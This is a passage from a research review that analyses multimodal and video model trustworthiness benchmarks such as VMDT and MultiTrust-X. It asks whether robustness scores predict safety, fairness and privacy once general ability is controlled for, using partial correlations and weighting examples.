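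Preference optimization and steering failed because they pushed the model toward text whether the text came first or second. Qwen2.5-VL favored the second source, so the push helped when the image came second and hurt when the text came second. Fine-tuning avoided this harm but barely helped when the image came first, perhaps because all the false passages in its training data were pictures. It did make the model somewhat more selective, as the share of false pictures the model followed fell from 93% to 83% while the share of true ones rose from 80% to 84%.

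Training that covers conflicts in both directions seems more promising. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) compares ways of training a model to follow sound when an image contradicts it. Training on all four combinations of audio and image evidence raised the rate at which the model followed the sound from 42.8% to 61.3%, while training on conflicts in a single direction raised it only to 45.1%. Deng and colleagues also mixed their training data, using true, false and irrelevant descriptions as well as text-only questions. With just 1,000 examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, but its accuracy with true text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it had also become slightly too likely to disregard text.

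If developers already know which source an application should trust, they can steer the model toward it without training. Pan and colleagues increased the attention of 30 selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to the trusted source and reduced their attention to the other. The model then followed the image in 79.5% of conflicts when the image was trusted, up from 47.3%, and the text in 86.8% when the text was trusted, up from 42.2%. Removing the untrusted source worked slightly better, at 85.4% for the image alone and 87.9% for the text alone. But removal discards useful evidence when the sources agree, and the model scored 94.5% in those cases when given both. Pan and colleagues therefore built a version that compares the model's predictions from each source alone and intervenes strongly only when they differ.

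## What other studies across many models show

If robustness goes with overall trustworthiness, the two should be correlated when many models are compared, whatever the models, attacks and scoring rules. Besides Trust-videoLLMs, two large benchmarks publish enough scores to check this. Neither changes the order of video frames, so they don't measure temporal robustness, and the models they cover are now old.

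### Nineteen video models

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models from seven families in *VMDT* on safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness. To test adversarial robustness, they attacked three open models with perturbations bounded by 8/255, kept the 1,523 perturbed clips that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and showed these clips to the 19 models.

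Attacked models gave wrong answers to 85% to 94% of the questions they had answered correctly on the clean clip, but the attack transferred poorly to other models. The 19 models lost 2.2 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 5.8 for Amazon's Nova Pro. If the attack changed a tenth of the answers, each drop has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or somewhat more because many questions appear two or three times. Nova Pro's loss is therefore much larger than chance would explain, unlike most differences in the Trust-videoLLMs attack.

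To study size, Potter and colleagues fitted a regression that compares models within the same family. These are the estimated changes when a model becomes ten times larger:

| Measure | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions that invite hallucination | +11.1 points | Better |
| Accuracy on attacked clips | +8.0 points | Better |
| Drop in accuracy under attack | −1.1 points | Better |
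| Bias toward giving men higher-status jobs (scale −1 to 1) | +0.036 | Worse |
| Bias toward giving older people higher-status jobs (same scale) | +0.048 | Worse |
| Historical errors in favor of diversity (scale 0 to 1) | −0.093 | Better |
| Success at guessing where a driving video was filmed | +6.9 points | Worse, but not significant |

The sizes of the commercial models are guesses, although the trends survived four other sets of guesses.

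The paper's results only partly support its summary that unfairness and privacy risks rise with scale. Across all 19 models, larger models were better at guessing locations (correlation 0.54), but the trend within families could be due to chance. Larger models also had stronger stereotypes but made fewer historical errors, and the improvement on historical errors was the bigger effect, so in five of the six families with more than one size, the largest model has a higher combined fairness score than the smallest.

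Safety had almost no correlation with size among the 14 open models (0.09). The five commercial models produced harmful content in 1% to 23% of cases, compared with 36% to 54% for the open ones. Safety training is a more likely reason for that gap than size.

### How the five scores go together

Potter and colleagues score each model from 0 to 100 on every dimension but publish no correlations between them. The rank correlations below are calculated from their printed scores. With 19 independent models, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.46 about one time in twenty.

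| Adversarial robustness compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resistance to hallucination | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 0.11 |
| Privacy | −0.25 |
| Safety | −0.41 |
| Average of all five dimensions | 0.49 |
| Average of the other four dimensions | −0.05 |

The apparent correlation between adversarial robustness and overall trustworthiness disappears when adversarial robustness is excluded from the total score. Any comparison of a component with a total that includes it has the same problem.

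Robustness is strongly related only to hallucination, probably because the two tests are similar. Both consist largely of multiple-choice questions about clips from the same two collections. The robustness score is also a model's accuracy on attacked clips, although elsewhere the paper measures vulnerability by how much accuracy drops under attack. Ranking the models by accuracy on clean clips gives almost the same order (0.96), so the robustness score mostly reflects how well a model understands short videos.

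Ranking by the drop gives a quite different order, with a correlation of only 0.32 between the two. For example, LLaVA-Video-7B has the lowest accuracy under attack of all 19 models but the fourth-smallest drop. The drop is also only weakly correlated with the other four dimensions (0.18).

The privacy score equals 100 minus a model's success at guessing locations, so a model that cannot guess or refuses to gets full marks. A similar floor problem favored Video-ChatGPT in Trust-videoLLMs. VideoLLaMA2-72B gave no answer about 97% of the time, scored 100 for privacy and came third overall. Nova Pro came second, helped by a privacy score of 85. The test set has 200 videos, but every percentage printed for Nova Pro and five other models is a multiple of five, which is consistent with these models having been tested on only 20.

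Models from the same family are also not independent evidence. Seven of the 19 models belong to the InternVL2.5 family, and among them, accuracy under attack correlates positively with the average of the other four dimensions (0.74). When scores are averaged within each family, the correlation across the seven families is −0.64. Neither figure is firm with so few data points, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that members of a family share most of their training and differ mainly in size, so several abilities rise together. Families differ in how much safety training they received, and those with the most here, such as Claude, were not the best at answering questions about attacked clips. The overall correlation of −0.05 mixes these two patterns.

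### Why the weights matter

When some dimensions improve with size and others get worse, the choice of weights decides whether larger models are more trustworthy. The smallest and largest InternVL2.5 models show this:

| Dimension | 1B model | 78B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 54.1 | 52.7 | −1.4 |
| Hallucination | 38.2 | 66.0 | +27.8 |
| Fairness | 82.0 | 84.5 | +2.5 |
| Privacy | 89.1 | 69.4 | −19.7 |
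| Adversarial robustness | 72.1 | 91.1 | +19.0 |
| Equal-weight average | 67.1 | 72.7 | +5.6 |

With equal weights, the large model wins by 5.6 points. Now let privacy have a weight $w$ and let the other four dimensions share the rest equally. The large model's lead becomes

$$\frac{1-w}{4}\,(-1.4 + 27.8 + 2.5 + 19.0) - 19.7\,w \approx 12.0 - 31.7\,w$$

which is negative once $w$ exceeds about 38%. Someone who films from a car and wants to keep the route private could reasonably give privacy that much weight, and would then prefer the small model.

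The correlation between robustness and the rest of trustworthiness also depends on how the other dimensions are weighted. In VMDT, it is 0.81 if the rest is only the hallucination score and −0.41 if it is only the safety score. Equal weighting is a convention, and there is no particular reason to think the resulting average measures a single underlying property.

A high average can also hide one very poor score. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a profile of eight dimensions, in which a critical safety failure overrides a good average. The profile lists capability separately from robustness, which would help with the problem of general ability discussed below.

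### Thirty models for still images

Zhang and colleagues covered 21 models in MultiTrust (2024) and added nine more in MultiTrust-X (2025), for a total of 30 models and 32 tasks. Each of the benchmark's five dimensions of trustworthiness has two parts, and one part of truthfulness is resistance to misleading input, including visual illusions.

Overall trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.69 with general ability, as measured by MME and MMBench, two ordinary tests of image understanding. Truthfulness, avoidance of toxic output and awareness of private information were related to each other, perhaps because all three require a model to recognize what is in the picture. Most of the other parts of trustworthiness were only weakly related.

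Two of the exceptions are CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, which resisted adversarial images much better than most open models but ranked 24th and 17th overall. Zhang and colleagues point out that both use large, specialized image encoders, so perturbations computed on other models may transfer to them less well. LLaVA-1.5 and its variants scored much lower, from 28 to 39. The similarity between a model's encoder and the attacked one probably doesn't predict whether the model protects private data.

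### General ability as a common cause

Strong models tend to do well on most tests, including tests of robustness and many tests of trustworthiness. Two scores can therefore be correlated across models even if neither affects the other. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. Their method works in three steps:

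1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary ability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its ability score.
3. Correlate each safety benchmark with this ability score.

Other research has found that many safety benchmarks for language models correlate strongly with general ability. Scores on these benchmarks may therefore improve just because models become more capable.

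A partial correlation goes one step further and estimates how closely two scores would go together among models of equal ability. If $x$ is a robustness score, $y$ the rest of trustworthiness and $g$ general ability, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that ability alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result to run from −1 to 1.

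The published MultiTrust-X scores allow a rough version of this test. The calculation excludes the top five models because safety training could raise their scores regardless of ability. Four of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fifth, Phi-3.5-Vision, had extensive safety training before release. For the other 25 models, the average of the safety, fairness and privacy scores can represent the rest of trustworthiness. The other half of truthfulness can represent ability, since it covers tasks such as recognizing objects and reasoning about scenes, some of which Zhang and colleagues also use to measure general ability.

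| Component | Correlation with ability | Correlation with safety, fairness and privacy | The same, with ability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misleading input | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

For the first row, with a correlation of 0.69 between ability and the rest of trustworthiness, the calculation is

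$$\frac{0.53 - 0.71 \times 0.69}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.71^2)(1 - 0.69^2)}} \approx 0.08$$

All three components of robustness correlate moderately with the rest of trustworthiness, but these correlations almost disappear after controlling for ability. The ability score alone also predicts safety, fairness and privacy better than any of the three components does.

Resistance to misleading input correlates most strongly with the other components, but it is also the component most closely related to ability. Multimodal interaction, whose ranking is closest to the overall ranking in Trust-videoLLMs, may also be closely related to ability.

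With only 25 models, each partial correlation has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.4, so a modest relation could still exist. Several of the models are also closely related, which makes the true interval wider.

The choice of ability measure can bias the result in either direction. A noisy measure leaves some of the effect of ability in the partial correlation, while one that closely resembles the robustness test can remove some of the robustness as well. For example, controlling for accuracy on the clean versions of the VMDT clips lowers the correlation between robustness and hallucination from 0.81 to 0.39, but what then remains of accuracy under attack is little more than the drop from clean accuracy.

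Robustness can still be important when the partial correlation is zero. A model may resist misleading prompts because it sees better, and users benefit from that resistance whatever its source. But if a robustness test adds nothing to an ordinary ability test, it cannot improve predictions of how a model handles private data or harmful requests.

### Changing one component at a time

Experiments on a single model avoid most of these problems, because the researcher decides what changes. Zhang and colleagues applied eight published remedies to LLaVA-1.5-7B, including FARE, the adversarially trained encoder, which targets robustness, and VLGuard, a set of training examples that are mostly refusals of harmful requests.

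| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Basic ability | Resistance to jailbreaking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.5 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 37.4 | 48.5 |
| With FARE encoder | 75.0 | 63.9 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 50.2 |
| With VLGuard training | 34.4 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 97.6 | 67.4 |

FARE raised adversarial robustness by nearly 47 points but the overall score by less than two. Adversarial robustness is one of ten equally weighted parts of that score, so its gain alone should have added about 4.7 points, which means the other nine parts got worse on average. FARE also lowered out-of-distribution robustness by 10 points. VLGuard added 19 points to the overall score but only six to adversarial robustness.

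Some of the losses may come from how the scores were compared. Three of the eight remedies act only while the model generates an answer, without changing its parameters, yet all three appear to lower the scores for misleading input and for bias by 8 to 10 points. FARE's scores on these two parts fell by 13 and 10 points. A likely reason for these drops is that Zhang and colleagues tested the remedies on a subset of the tasks, while the original model's scores match those from the full benchmark. This difference could explain why FARE's overall gain is so small. It doesn't explain the split between robustness and safety, because FARE changed most of the safety, fairness and privacy scores by only a few points.

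The experiment tested only LLaVA-1.5, which had little safety training to begin with, so the results may not generalize. Still, it shows that a developer can greatly improve either a model's safety or its robustness to adversarial images with little or no improvement in the other.

### What a better study would need

A sound test of whether robustness goes with overall trustworthiness would score every component of robustness the same way. It would include a clean and a disturbed version of each question and report both accuracies for every model. Readers could then calculate absolute scores and drops, or compare each model's disturbed accuracy with what its clean accuracy predicts, as research on image classifiers does to measure effective robustness. Each component would also need a second clean run for comparison and enough questions for the differences between models to exceed sampling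 error.

The measure of overall trustworthiness should exclude robustness. It should also exclude any test that uses the same questions or format as the robustness tests, because the correlation would then partly reflect a shared skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions about short clips. Failures to answer should be recorded separately, so that a model doesn't get credit for protecting privacy when it simply gave no answer. Because the weights are a matter of choice, the researchers should fix them before seeing the results and report how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable weights.

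The study should measure general ability with several ordinary benchmarks that share no material with either set of measures being compared. It would then report each correlation with and without controlling for ability.

The sample would have to consist of independent model families rather than many sizes and variants of a few models. A study needs about 29 independent families to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85, which may be more than exist. Determining whether one component predicts trustworthiness better than another usually requires even more families, because the difference between two correlations tends to be smaller than either correlation.

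Finally, the researchers should test their conclusion on models they did not use to reach it. They could compare a formula that predicts trustworthiness from ability alone with one that also uses the robustness scores. For each model family, they would fit both formulas to the other families and predict the scores of the one left out. A harder test would fit both formulas to this year's models and apply them to next year's. If the second formula does not predict the new models better than the first, the robustness tests add no information about the rest of trustworthiness.
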